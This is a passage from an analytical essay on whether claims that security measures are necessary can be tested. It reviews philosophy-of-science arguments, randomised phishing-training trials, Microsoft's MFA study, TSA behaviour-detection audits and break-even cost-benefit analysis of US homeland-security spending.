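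Spring and colleagues argue that a science needs structured observation, which includes case studies and natural experiments as well as experiments. They are replying to the common claim that experiments in security are impossible. Astronomers, for example, study supernovae without being able to cause them. Researchers on passwords have interviewed people about how they think about security, asked 49 students about password re-use, analysed hundreds of thousands of leaked passwords, and run trials of the meters that rate a new password's strength. Technology changes quickly, so results may soon be out of date, but this is a smaller obstacle than it seems because some experiments are also quick. An automated system can run a piece of malicious software in isolation, record which addresses it contacts and publish them for defenders to block, all within about fifteen minutes.

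Another complaint is that nobody can reproduce results in security. Spring and colleagues distinguish eight senses of reproducing a result, three of them statistical, and say that critics tend to demand all eight at once. Few findings in any science have met all eight. For example, a rule might make a monitoring system raise an alarm at suspicious network traffic. To check the rule, a researcher can replay the same recorded traffic through the same system, rewrite the rule for different software, change one setting, try the rule on another network, or look for the same attack by other means.

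In response to JASON's point that security has no laws of nature, Spring and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that even the laws of physics describe our models and not the world directly. They recommend looking for mechanisms instead. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions produce the thing we want to explain. For example, someone investigating a break-in knows that the intruder must have exploited a weakness at some stage. She may find that an employee's browser picked up malicious code from a web page, then trace which sites delivered the code and block them. On the blog Bentham's Gaze, Spring added that it is strange to ask for a law of nature when people built the devices under study.

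Spring and colleagues also reject JASON's call for a common language. Theoretical and experimental physicists don't share one. They exchange ideas through a limited vocabulary developed where their fields meet, in what the historian Peter Galison calls a trading zone. Galison had presented to JASON, and Spring and colleagues believe that JASON misunderstood him. In security, economists study what users will spend money on and usability researchers study what users will give their attention to. Both set limits on what a site can require of its users, without having to agree on every term.

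Spring and colleagues reject the remaining complaint, that security is only engineering. They argue that security needs engineers to build things using models, scientists to generalise from observations, and forensic investigators to reconstruct past events, and that each depends on the others.

These are good answers to people who say that security can't be a science. But Herley and van Oorschot don't say that, and they agree that it is pointless to look for laws like those of physics. A field's members can also give unsound advice even if the field is a science. Spring and colleagues ask what there is to refute in security, and their example is statements about who is authorised to do what, but those are policy decisions. A better example is the belief that people who have to include a symbol will choose random-looking passwords, which was false under any philosophy of science.

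### Claims that expire and claims that improve

In *Towards a Science of Trust*, Pavlovic (2015) sides with Popper and argues that security resembles science in its logic. Physicists can never prove a theory right, only fail to prove it wrong. Similarly, a designer whose system has passed every test knows only that nobody has yet shown it to be insecure. Cryptographers have long accepted that every key has a lifetime, and Pavlovic says the same of every security claim.

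JASON gives the example of passwords on the original Unix operating system. They had up to eight characters, which allowed about 2⁵³ (nine million billion) possibilities, and this seemed plenty at the time. By 2010 eight characters were no longer enough, because one processor core could test about 32 million guesses a second against a stolen password file, and a thousand cores could try every possibility in about three days.

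Necessity claims rarely expire like this. Attackers' progress occasionally makes a measure pointless, as when faster computers removed one of the arguments for changing passwords, but it usually shows only that a defence has become too weak.

Pavlovic's discussion of trust suggests why necessity claims are so durable. He contrasts courts that presume the accused innocent until proven guilty with medieval ordeals, where the accused had to prove their innocence. Someone who says that a measure is necessary places the burden of proof as the ordeals did. Any system without the measure counts as insecure until somebody proves otherwise, and on Pavlovic's own account nobody can ever prove that a system is secure. The opposite presumption also carries a risk, since a bank that waits for proof of guilt may not get it until a theft has happened.

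More recently, Böhme has proposed a research method based on searching for failures. He draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that even mathematical theorems develop through counterexamples. When someone finds a case that doesn't fit a proof, mathematicians sharpen the theorem or its definitions. Böhme wants security researchers to work in the same way. They would begin with a system, a list of the properties it must have, a list of assumptions and a proof that the properties hold. They would then attack the real system. After each successful attack, they would repair both the system and the part of their reasoning that missed the flaw, produce a new proof and attack again.

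Böhme's view is a sensible response to the gap between proofs and real systems. He would treat the attack on SSH as a normal step in improving a proof, not as a reason to give up on proofs. He agrees with Herley and van Oorschot that no proof can guarantee the security of a real system, but he thinks repeated attacks can narrow the gap.

However, his counterexamples are all successful attacks, so they correct only sufficiency claims. A successful attack can lead researchers to add a required property or to drop an assumption under which the system seemed secure. Both changes make the requirements stricter, and no step in the procedure removes a property because the system would have been safe without it. Over many rounds the list of requirements would grow much as Herley describes, although each addition would at least respond to a demonstrated attack rather than an imagined one.

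Researchers could extend the procedure to test for redundancy by removing one protection at a time from a copy of the system and repeating all the known attacks. If every attack still failed, that protection would be unnecessary against those attacks. It might still be necessary against others, so the test would not refute an open-ended claim that the protection is necessary. It would, however, give the owner a reason to ask what the protection was for.

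### If we give up Popper's criterion

Herley's formal result holds even if Spring and colleagues are right that we should stop asking whether claims are falsifiable. It depends only on the premise that nobody can observe that a system will never come to harm. Popper used the impossibility of such observations to separate science from non-science, but the premise is true whether or not we accept his criterion.

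Looking for mechanisms makes a practical difference. Someone who understands how a measure works knows when it can't work, and can see when two measures block the same step of the same attack and may not both be worth having. Forced password changes lost support in this way, after Zhang and colleagues weakened the explanation of how the changes were supposed to help.

Sceptics also gain from dropping the demand for definitive refutation, because weaker evidence, such as a large trial that finds no benefit, can then count against a measure.

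One-sided correction therefore remains a problem, but a less severe one than Herley suggests when he says that there is no way to reject a measure. Anyone who wants to keep a measure can appeal to an attack that nobody has described yet, and understanding how known attacks work can't rule that out. Spring and colleagues would presumably ask how the attack works and how the measure would stop it. Popper would ask what observation would count against the claim that the measure is necessary. For someone deciding whether to keep a measure, these questions are nearly equivalent, because a person who can answer Spring and colleagues has usually described something we could test.

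### Whether anyone can measure security

The Defense Department's original complaint was about measurement, and there is an argument that it can't be resolved even in principle. JASON pointed out that a metric can include only what somebody has observed, which excludes attacks that haven't been invented yet. Two networks could score the same on every metric while one of them had a disastrous flaw. Böhme adds that a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. The number of known flaws in a program may therefore depend more on how many people have looked for them than on how many there are.

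Attempts to quantify security also have a poor record. Herley and van Oorschot cite a survey by Vilhelm Verendel, who found little evidence that the numbers represented security correctly. Researchers had rarely checked their methods against data and had taken many assumptions from other fields.

JASON's comparison with medicine is a partial answer. Doctors have no unit of health, but they can measure particular things, such as blood test results or deaths from influenza, and they have greatly improved people's health. The comparison is imperfect because diseases don't seek out the people with the weakest protection, as thieves may. But it shows that a field can make progress without a single measure of what it is trying to improve.

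The fact that security can't be observed directly also doesn't rule out a science of it. Spring and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward, who noted that nobody observes the melting point of lead. Scientists take many thermometer readings, each with some error, and infer from them that lead melts at 327°C. They can check a thermometer against known temperatures, however, while a proposed scale of security has no such reference. Verendel's finding is therefore a serious criticism of existing scales, but it doesn't prove that every possible scale must fail.

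A more unusual measure of security is the price of an attack. Brokers buy working attacks on popular phones, and Böhme reports that they were paying $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete one until a newcomer offered $20 million. An executive at Google took the higher offer as a sign that phones had become harder to attack. Unlike a count of past attacks, a price reflects the difficulty of finding flaws that the defenders don't know about. But it also rises when more buyers want to break into phones, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean better defences. A company can get similar information by offering a reward to anyone who finds a flaw. If nobody claims the reward, the flaws may be hard to find, or skilled people may not have thought it worth looking.

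The department's question was also easier to answer than the argument against measurement implies. The department wanted to know whether a change had made its networks more or less secure. An outcome test could in principle answer that for a stated kind of attack over a stated period, without an absolute scale. But nobody can measure protection against every attack that anyone will ever devise, and settling an open-ended claim that a measure is necessary would require knowing that.

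## Field tests of whether security measures change outcomes

For a few security measures, researchers and officials have tried to compare outcomes with and without the measure. Their evidence comes from randomised trials, account records, insurance claims and government audits, and its quality varies widely.

### Two trials of phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who falls for one lands on a web page that explains the mistake and how to spot the next one. Supporters of this method, called embedded training, claim that people who see the page fall for fewer fakes afterwards, which is easy to test.

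Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested a training page and email warnings at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The company picked 14,733 employees at random and sent each of them eight fake phishing emails between July 2019 and October 2020. A random half saw the training page if they fell for a fake, and the other half saw nothing. The company also divided the 14,733 at random into three groups, whose fake emails carried no warning, a short warning that the email looked suspicious, or a detailed warning that gave reasons. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", meaning submitting a password to the fake site or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

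| Group | Clicks per 100 emails | Dangerous actions per 100 emails |
|---|---|---|
| No training page | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Training page | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| No warning | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Short warning | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Detailed warning | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The half who were due to see the training page did worse, with 16% more clicks and 27% more dangerous actions. The page may have made employees feel protected. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is a guess, but the difference between the groups is too large to be chance. Lain and colleagues noted that they had tested one voluntary way of delivering training and that a compulsory course might do better.

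The warnings cut clicks by about two thirds, and adding reasons to them made no significant difference. However, the company put the warnings only on the fake emails, not on real emails that its filter had found suspicious but let through. Some employees may have learned that a warning meant an exercise, in which case warnings would help less in ordinary use.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023. They randomly assigned the employees to five groups of just under 4,000 each. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other groups saw one of four training pages, which were static or interactive, and either general or about the email the person had just fallen for.

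Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose click rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails used. This difference is also too large to be chance, but it amounts to one fewer click for every 59 fake emails. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a message about a change in vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook one in December would see its click rate fall sharply even if it trained nobody. Ho and colleagues think this may be why some earlier studies, which followed trained staff over time without a control group, reported large benefits.

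Most employees hardly looked at the training. Depending on the page, between 37% and 51% of sessions ended immediately, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake phishing email than those who received one and didn't finish it. This could mean that the training works when people do it, or that conscientious people both finish training and avoid phishing. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better than people who didn't. This is some evidence for it, but employees finished static pages more often than interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive ones may have been unusually careful.

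The medical centre also required everybody to take a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so they checked whether people clicked less often if they had taken the course recently, and found no sign that they did. This counts against the course having a benefit that fades within months, the pattern earlier research had suggested. It doesn't rule out a permanent benefit, which would have lowered click rates equally however long ago people had taken the course.

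The two trials differ on whether embedded training does slight harm or slight good, and neither found a large benefit. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, smaller trial that found a small improvement. But Ho and colleagues note that the trained employees in that trial did no better than employees who had only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Perhaps the reminder that phishing exists is what helps, and the lesson adds little.

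### From clicks to harm

Researchers count clicks on fake phishing emails, which are harmless, as a *proxy*, a stand-in for the harm they care about that is more common or easier to record. In a real attack, the victim usually has to do something more, such as typing a password, and the thief then has to get past any other defences. Lain and colleagues recorded about 73 dangerous actions for every 100 clicks. That ratio is probably too high, because the company couldn't detect people who opened an attachment and then stopped, and it didn't check whether the passwords people typed were real.

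A proxy can also make a measure look more useful than it is. Suppose twenty employees receive the same phishing email, their decisions are independent, and the thief needs only one of them to click. The chance that at least one does is 95% at the San Diego control group's average click rate and 92% at the trained groups' rate. The warnings in the Swiss trial lower the chance much more, from 88% to about 52%. If the harm instead grows with every account the thief gets into, a given percentage reduction in clicks reduces harm by about the same percentage.

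But counting clicks misses some possible benefits. Employees in the earlier trial had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and in the trial's last five months their reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. If training makes people report faster, it could protect a company without changing the click rate, but Ho and colleagues didn't measure reporting.

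### Accounts with and without a second factor

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, usually a code sent to a phone or an approval in an app. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how well MFA protects the accounts that organisations give their staff and customers. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which runs the login service they studied and makes one of the apps used for MFA.

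Between April and September 2022, Microsoft's reviewers examined accounts that had shown suspicious activity and confirmed break-ins to 1,525 accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it. The researchers then estimated what share of all break-ins the reviewers had caught, using a method that epidemiologists apply to under-reported events. They estimated roughly 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for the rest. This implies 59,414 break-ins among accounts with MFA, or 0.0079% of those accounts, and about 7.1 million among accounts without it, or 1.0071%. By these estimates, MFA reduces the risk of a break-in by 99.2%.

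Much of the estimated reduction depends on the scaling. The reviewers' own counts differ by a factor of ten, and adjusting for the estimated share of break-ins they caught multiplies that difference by twelve. If they had caught the same share in both groups, the reduction would still be about 91%. The sample also consisted of accounts that had aroused suspicion, so it would leave out an intruder who aroused none.

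These accounts were not randomly assigned to use MFA. People who choose MFA may be more careful in general. Employers usually make the choice for work accounts, and those that require MFA may also filter email better and close the accounts of people who leave. These differences would make MFA look more effective than it is. But some employers may require MFA because thieves attack them often, which would make it look less effective. Meyer and colleagues didn't adjust for any of these differences.

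On the headline figures, an account without MFA was 127 times as likely to be broken into. If employers that skip MFA were ten times as vulnerable for other reasons, a nearly thirteen-fold difference would still be due to MFA, which is a 92% reduction in risk. A ten-fold difference between employers seems like a lot, so I expect most of the effect to survive a proper adjustment.

 That conclusion leans on the scaling, though. With the reviewers' raw counts alone, a ten-fold difference between employers would explain nearly everything.

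Another part of the study avoids most of this difficulty. In Microsoft's sample of 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the reviewers found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had definitely tried to enter with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. This is the kind of conditional test Herley recommends, with the condition that a thief has the password and uses it. The test has no comparison group, but one is hardly necessary because the right password will normally open an account without MFA. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's app.

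The result also depends on who is attacking. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of personal accounts, in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

### Insurance claims and breaches

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that related security measures to outcomes at real organisations. The studies defined both measures and harms differently. A break-in at one account may cause no loss, whereas an insurance claim means that an organisation has suffered one. Woods and Seymour therefore compared how each study ranked the measures and looked for agreement.

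Two measures did consistently well. One was reducing the "attack surface", the parts of a network that an outsider can reach, for instance by closing unused connections. The other was installing security updates quickly, which was the second-best predictor of claims in a study covering November 2018 to June 2021. MFA did surprisingly badly in data from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared its clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Clients that had "hardened" their systems, by removing features an attacker could exploit, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure was 1.76 for staff training and 1.44 for MFA, the lowest of the eleven measures Marsh tested.

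A factor of 1.44 is a reduction of about 31%, far less than Microsoft's 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may be large firms with more capable attackers. The two figures could also both be right, because a measure can stop almost every attack of one kind and still make only a modest difference to an organisation's losses. MFA only stops attacks that involve logging in, so if a little under a third of claims began with a stolen password, even perfect MFA would prevent only that share.

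All of these figures are correlations, and some are suspicious. In one study of ransomware, where criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, 69% of the victims with MFA paid, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help victims recover locked files, so Woods and Seymour suspect that it is a sign of a well-run organisation that is better prepared in other ways. The same could be true of every measure on Marsh's list, since Marsh tested them one at a time. Financial firms illustrate the opposite bias. They invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because thieves are especially interested in them.

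Size can also distort the comparison. In a study of companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only 3% more. Because of problems like these, Woods and Böhme warned in *SoK* (2021) that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious. They concluded that the evidence available then could not show which measures reduce harm.

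Woods and Seymour are more optimistic, partly because they had access to industry data. Such data have their own bias, since a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its product doesn't work. But the measures that performed best were mostly routine tasks that an organisation's own staff can do, and nobody makes much money by recommending those. A more serious limitation is that many of the studies relied on scanning networks from outside, which shows open connections and old software but not how well a firm monitors its staff's computers. An internal measure may therefore lack good evidence only because the studies had no way to observe it.

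### Audits of behaviour detection at airports

Terrorist attacks are too rare to compare in this way, so officials have had to look for other evidence. From 2007 the TSA stationed officers at airports across the United States to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The officers assigned points for each sign, searched and questioned passengers who had enough points, and referred those who then passed a second threshold to the police. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress.

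The Department of Homeland Security had commissioned a test of the programme. Over eleven months in 2009 and 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers whom they had selected for their behaviour and 71,589 whom they were supposed to have selected at random. Passengers in the first group were between 4 and 52 times as likely to be "high-risk", depending on the definition. High-risk passengers were those who carried false documents or seriously prohibited items, or whom the police arrested.

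GAO found, however, that the random and behavioural groups had not received the same treatment. The officers knew how they had selected each passenger and may have searched the random ones less thoroughly. Passengers selected by behaviour also started with more points, so they needed fewer additional points to be referred to the police, and only passengers referred to the police could be arrested. Some officers didn't select at random. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger in that position. Airports also collected 61% of the random sample but only 33% of the behavioural sample between July and September, and people who fly in summer differ from those who fly in winter.

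The outcomes were also proxies. In two later years, officers at 49 airports selected about 61,000 passengers. Police arrested 365 of them, for reasons such as drugs, outstanding warrants and immigration offences. When JASON reviewed behaviour detection for the Defense Department in 2008, it pointed out that someone carrying drugs may be nervous, but that this doesn't show that a terrorist would be.

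GAO also checked the explanation of how the programme was meant to work. In reviews covering more than 400 studies, people who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret some of the signs differently. Individual officers selected between 0 and 26 passengers in 160 hours of work, and the number depended more on the airport than on anything else GAO examined.

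The programme could have been tested on the people it was meant to catch. GAO (2011) told Congress that people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through airports where the programme operated, and the Associated Press put their number at 16 or more. GAO proposed studying airport video of such people, which might reveal behaviour that terrorists have in common or show that they generally don't behave in any distinctive way. This was a good test because the second result would have counted against the programme. The TSA agreed that studying the video could be useful.

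By 2017 the TSA had shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (July 2017) reported that only three of the sources contained valid evidence for the signs, and that 28 of the 36 signs had none. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces and similar material.

These audits show that after ten years the TSA had no good evidence for its behaviour detection programme. They don't show that behaviour detection fails. GAO said in 2013 that part of the department's data was too unreliable to show whether the behavioural signs could identify threats.

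### Improvement without necessity

MFA has the strongest evidence of any measure discussed here, but that evidence doesn't show that MFA is necessary. About 99% of the accounts without it were unharmed during the five months. If the risk were constant and the same for every account, it would take more than 28 years for half of them to be broken into. As with Herley's own password, going unharmed for a fixed period refutes only the claim that a measure is necessary to avoid harm within that period. The break-ins at accounts *with* MFA refute the claim that it is sufficient. Good evidence supports the improvement claim, that MFA greatly reduces break-ins by thieves who have a password.

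The phishing trials are evidence against a training benefit of five percentage points or more, because Ho and colleagues planned their groups to be large enough to detect a difference of that size. A supporter can reply that better training would work, and Ho and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. The reply is fair once, provided that the supporter describes the better training and its expected benefit before the next trial.

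The insurance evidence is harder to classify. Closing unused connections and installing updates are associated with fewer claims in several independent datasets, and there is a clear reason why they should help. Woods and Seymour, citing Spring and colleagues, regard correlation backed by technical understanding as a reliable way forward. That seems a reasonable basis for concluding that the measures probably help, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than a figure like 5.58 suggests.

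### Why there are so few tests

Secrecy is one obstacle. The department asked twelve outside experts to judge its test of behaviour detection but didn't show them the detailed list of signs, the data or the complete final report, and several felt this hampered their work. Terrorists could read a published list, which is a good reason not to publish it but a weaker reason to withhold it from the department's own advisers. Commercial contracts can also require secrecy. Ho and colleagues couldn't publish the training pages they had tested because the medical centre's contract with the supplier forbade it.

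Some benefits are also hard to observe. The US government spent about $800 million in the 2015 financial year on air marshals, armed officers who travel on certain flights, and officials say that one of their main purposes is to deter attacks. GAO's *Aviation Security* (September 2017) found that the TSA had no information on how well the marshals or any of its other aviation measures deterred attacks. The TSA replied that deterrence is difficult to measure. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that a direct comparison would take far too long, but GAO pointed to other methods that the agency could try.

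Leaving a group unprotected is also an ethical problem. The phishing trials largely avoided it because the emails were harmless, but they raised others. The employees knew that their employers ran exercises, though the company in the earlier trial told nobody about the study, in case people changed their behaviour. Lain and colleagues acknowledged that such experiments can waste employees' time and make them distrust the company. The company cancelled one fake email, which imitated a fraud using the chief executive's name, after it caused confusion.

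A trial of MFA would be harder to justify, because the control group would face real thieves. After results like Microsoft's, few people would agree to leave half of their accounts with only a password. But before there is any evidence, nobody knows whether the control group is worse off without the measure. People who are convinced that it is necessary will still think it reckless to withhold it, so their conviction can prevent a test that might have changed their minds.

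Organisations can sometimes get round this by choosing at random who receives a measure first. Meyer and colleagues say that MFA use grew by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022, so many organisations must have been introducing it. Any that did so in stages could have drawn lots for the order without making anyone wait longer than the schedule already required. If 1% of unprotected accounts suffer a break-in every five months and MFA prevents 90% of break-ins, about 1,100 accounts with MFA and 1,100 still waiting for it would be enough to detect the difference in five months. More would be needed if break-ins spread from one colleague to another.

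## Deciding whether to pay for a measure whose need is untested

Even a staggered trial starts only after somebody has decided to buy the measure. That person can make a reasoned decision despite Herley's argument, because the decision doesn't need a claim that observation could refute. A homeowner who doesn't believe her house will burn down still buys fire insurance, after comparing the premium with how likely a fire is and what it would cost her. A bank can likewise compare the cost of a security measure with the losses it can expect to avoid.

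A commenter on Schneier's post about Herley's paper gave an example of such reasoning. When self-spreading programs called worms were common, companies fixed flaws almost overnight if worms could exploit them. Attackers later turned from seeking attention to making money, worms became much rarer, and companies went back to fixing those flaws in their regular updates. Nobody had shown that overnight repairs were unnecessary, but they were no longer worth the trouble.

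### Precaution and its limits

Paying for a measure without proof that it is needed is most reasonable when the loss would be vast or irreversible. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but the same chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $100 million a year. When a loss is irreversible, the defender can't wait for an attack and then repair the damage. A bank that can refund its customers can wait for the first theft before adding a measure, but waiting is unacceptable if the first attack would kill a thousand people. Some AI developers reason this way about their models.

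However, a bank can't use precaution alone to decide which warnings to act on. Herley points out that accepting every unfalsifiable claim is incompatible with a limited budget, so the bank needs a rule for choosing among them. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" can't be that rule, because it supports stronger locks, more guards and longer passwords equally well.

Precaution can also support both sides of a decision. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, quote Schneier's example of deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. The plant could melt down, but without it society could run short of power and collapse. Security measures also carry their own dangers. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays and costs at US airports lead to at least 500 extra road deaths a year because some passengers drive instead of flying.

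An article on defence policy in Regulation (2008) argued that when people invoke the precautionary principle under uncertainty, they usually decide according to their prior political preferences. Cost-benefit analysis forces people to list the costs on both sides, although it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

A bad rule for deciding what to protect can be worse than no rule. According to Mueller and Stewart, the US Department of Homeland Security often gave potential targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80, while one that terrorists were certain to attack might score 70. Multiplying the likelihood by the loss would have given the first target a score of zero.

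### Break-even analysis

Suppose an attack would cost a bank L, and the chance of one in a given year is p without the measure. If the measure prevents a fraction r of the loss, it saves p × r × L a year on average. A measure that costs C a year pays for itself when this saving is greater than C, which means

p > C/(rL)

A security measure breaks even when the yearly chance of attack equals the measure's yearly cost divided by the loss it would prevent in an attack. We can calculate this break-even chance without knowing the actual chance, and then ask whether the actual chance is likely to be higher or lower. For example, a measure that costs $1 million a year and prevents half of a $100 million loss breaks even at 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2% a year, which is one attack every fifty years on average.

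In the earlier example, the consultant put the yearly risk at 20% and the bank put it at 1%. The measure is well worth its price at 20% but not at 1%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would, after ten years with neither the measure nor an incident, give the bank's figure a probability of 89%. But her average estimate of the risk would still be about 3%, because she would give the consultant's much higher figure a probability of 11%. At that risk she should buy the measure, even though she thinks the bank is probably right.

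After fourteen years without an incident, her average would fall to 1.9%, and the measure would no longer be worth its cost. A record without incidents can therefore change the decision.

An attacker, unlike a storm, chooses what to do and may adapt to the measure, so any probability we give an attack is partly a judgement. Herley replies that people who justify measures with unfalsifiable claims are already making subjective judgements of plausibility. He adds that changing methods usually takes attackers effort or money, which makes probabilities more useful than critics suggest.

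### Mueller and Stewart on homeland security

Mueller and Stewart applied this method to the increase in US spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11). By 2009, the country was spending about $75 billion a year more than before the attacks: $50 billion in federal homeland-security spending, $15 billion in intelligence spending and $10 billion in state and local spending. They left out delays to passengers, private spending and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

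They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points. With C at $75 billion and r at 0.45, the break-even frequency depends only on the loss from each attack.

| Loss from each attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed, without the new spending, to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The failed Times Square bombing of 2010, had it succeeded | 1,667 a year |
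| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 (a high estimate) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York | One every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase was far too large. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they counted 54 cases since 9/11 of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States. These terrorists killed 19 people there in twelve years.

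The method doesn't reject every measure. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. With one attack on the scale of 9/11 every 60 years, that spending would pay for itself if it prevented 90% of the losses. Mueller and Stewart say some people might find this plausible. They also judged that stronger cockpit doors were worth the money, but that air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme, reduced the risk negligibly compared with the alternatives. Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* examines an alternative that would cut the air marshals' budget by 75%, to $300 million, and spend $44 million on training and arming pilots and $13.5 million on a second barrier to protect the cockpit when its door is open.

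### Objections to their figures

Attacks may have been few because of the spending, which makes it hard to judge a measure from quiet years when it was in place. Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* addresses this problem by looking at foiled plots. It counts 124 Islamist plots against the United States from 9/11 to the end of 2017, of which the authorities stopped 97. Most of the plotters were amateurs with little ability to get weapons, and the paper estimates that leaving them alone might have raised the death toll from six a year to 12 or 18. The spending would have had to save 11,797 lives a year to be justified.

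Foiled plots are useful evidence, but they leave out people whom security deterred from plotting at all. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined terrorist can easily find an unguarded target, so guarding some targets can't explain why there were so few attacks overall. This is persuasive about guards and scanners, but less so about surveillance and policing, which can work whatever target the plotter chooses. *Partitioning the Expected Value of Countermeasures with an Application to Terrorism* describes a framework that would at least make the dispute clearer, by valuing deterrence separately from reduced vulnerability and reduced damage.

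The past may also be a poor guide to the worst attacks. Mueller and Stewart reply that deaths from tornadoes vary up to twenty-fold from year to year, and analysts still study them. But their figures show that deaths from terrorism vary much more. Of the 3,463 people whom terrorists killed in the United States between 1970 and 2016, 2,982 died in 2001. An analyst who had averaged annual deaths up to 2000 would have forecast about 12 for 2001.

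Their better reply is that several people made definite forecasts of a catastrophe, and these did badly. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade "more likely than not". In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or otherwise, at 20% a year. If he had been right, the chance of going the next eleven years without one, as happened, would have been only 9%. Those years are strong evidence against 20%, but not against 1% or 2%. The table's break-even figure for a nuclear bomb is 3.3% a year, so the dispute is closer for the largest attacks than for the smallest. Mueller and Stewart add that anyone who fears a nuclear bomb should pay for measures against nuclear bombs, not for guards at ordinary buildings.

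Another objection is that the harm from an attack includes the fear and overreaction that follow. A Cato Institute post on the tenth anniversary of 9/11 replies that this comes close to saying we must overreact to terrorism to avoid overreacting to it. The post gives more credit to the argument that counterterrorism provides a sense of justice and security as well as safety. We might reasonably pay extra for those feelings, but we need a cost-benefit analysis to know how much extra, and some evidence that the measures reassure people rather than alarm them.

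Break-even analysis also treats a sure loss of $1 million as equivalent to a 1% chance of losing $100 million. A bank that would be bankrupted by the larger loss has good reason to pay more than $1 million to avoid that risk, just as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected losses. Governments can spread losses over a whole population, and the US Office of Management and Budget recommends that they ignore risk aversion. Mueller and Stewart's approach is therefore better suited to a national budget than to a small firm's.

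### From "is it needed?" to "how often?"

As the objections show, the method gives people who disagree about whether homeland security is necessary a question they can investigate, which is whether there would otherwise be 33 attacks a year like the London bombings. They can examine foiled plots, other countries' records and the prices that insurers charge. In 2009, for instance, the median terrorism premium on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. The government was sharing insurers' terrorism losses at the time, so the true expected loss may have been somewhat higher.

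The fraction r is often the least well-supported number. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) therefore solved for r instead of p when examining a rule that required travellers to show specified documents at US land borders. An insurance-industry model, based partly on experts' judgements, put annual losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The rule would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by 7% to 13%. If the true losses were half as large, it would have to reduce them by 14% to 26%. LaTourrette and Willis emphasised that this method calculates the reduction a rule needs to achieve, not the reduction it will achieve. They also warned against counting only the attacks that a measure blocks, since attackers may move to other targets.

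British officials used the method for a bill that would extend cybersecurity rules to more companies at a net cost of £1.2 billion. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, discusses their calculation in *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025). The officials couldn't estimate how many attacks the bill would prevent, so they instead calculated that preventing one attack per business would more than cover each business's costs. This is a useful start, but it supports the bill only when combined with estimates of how often such businesses suffer attacks and what share of those attacks the rules would stop.

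### Who should have to show what

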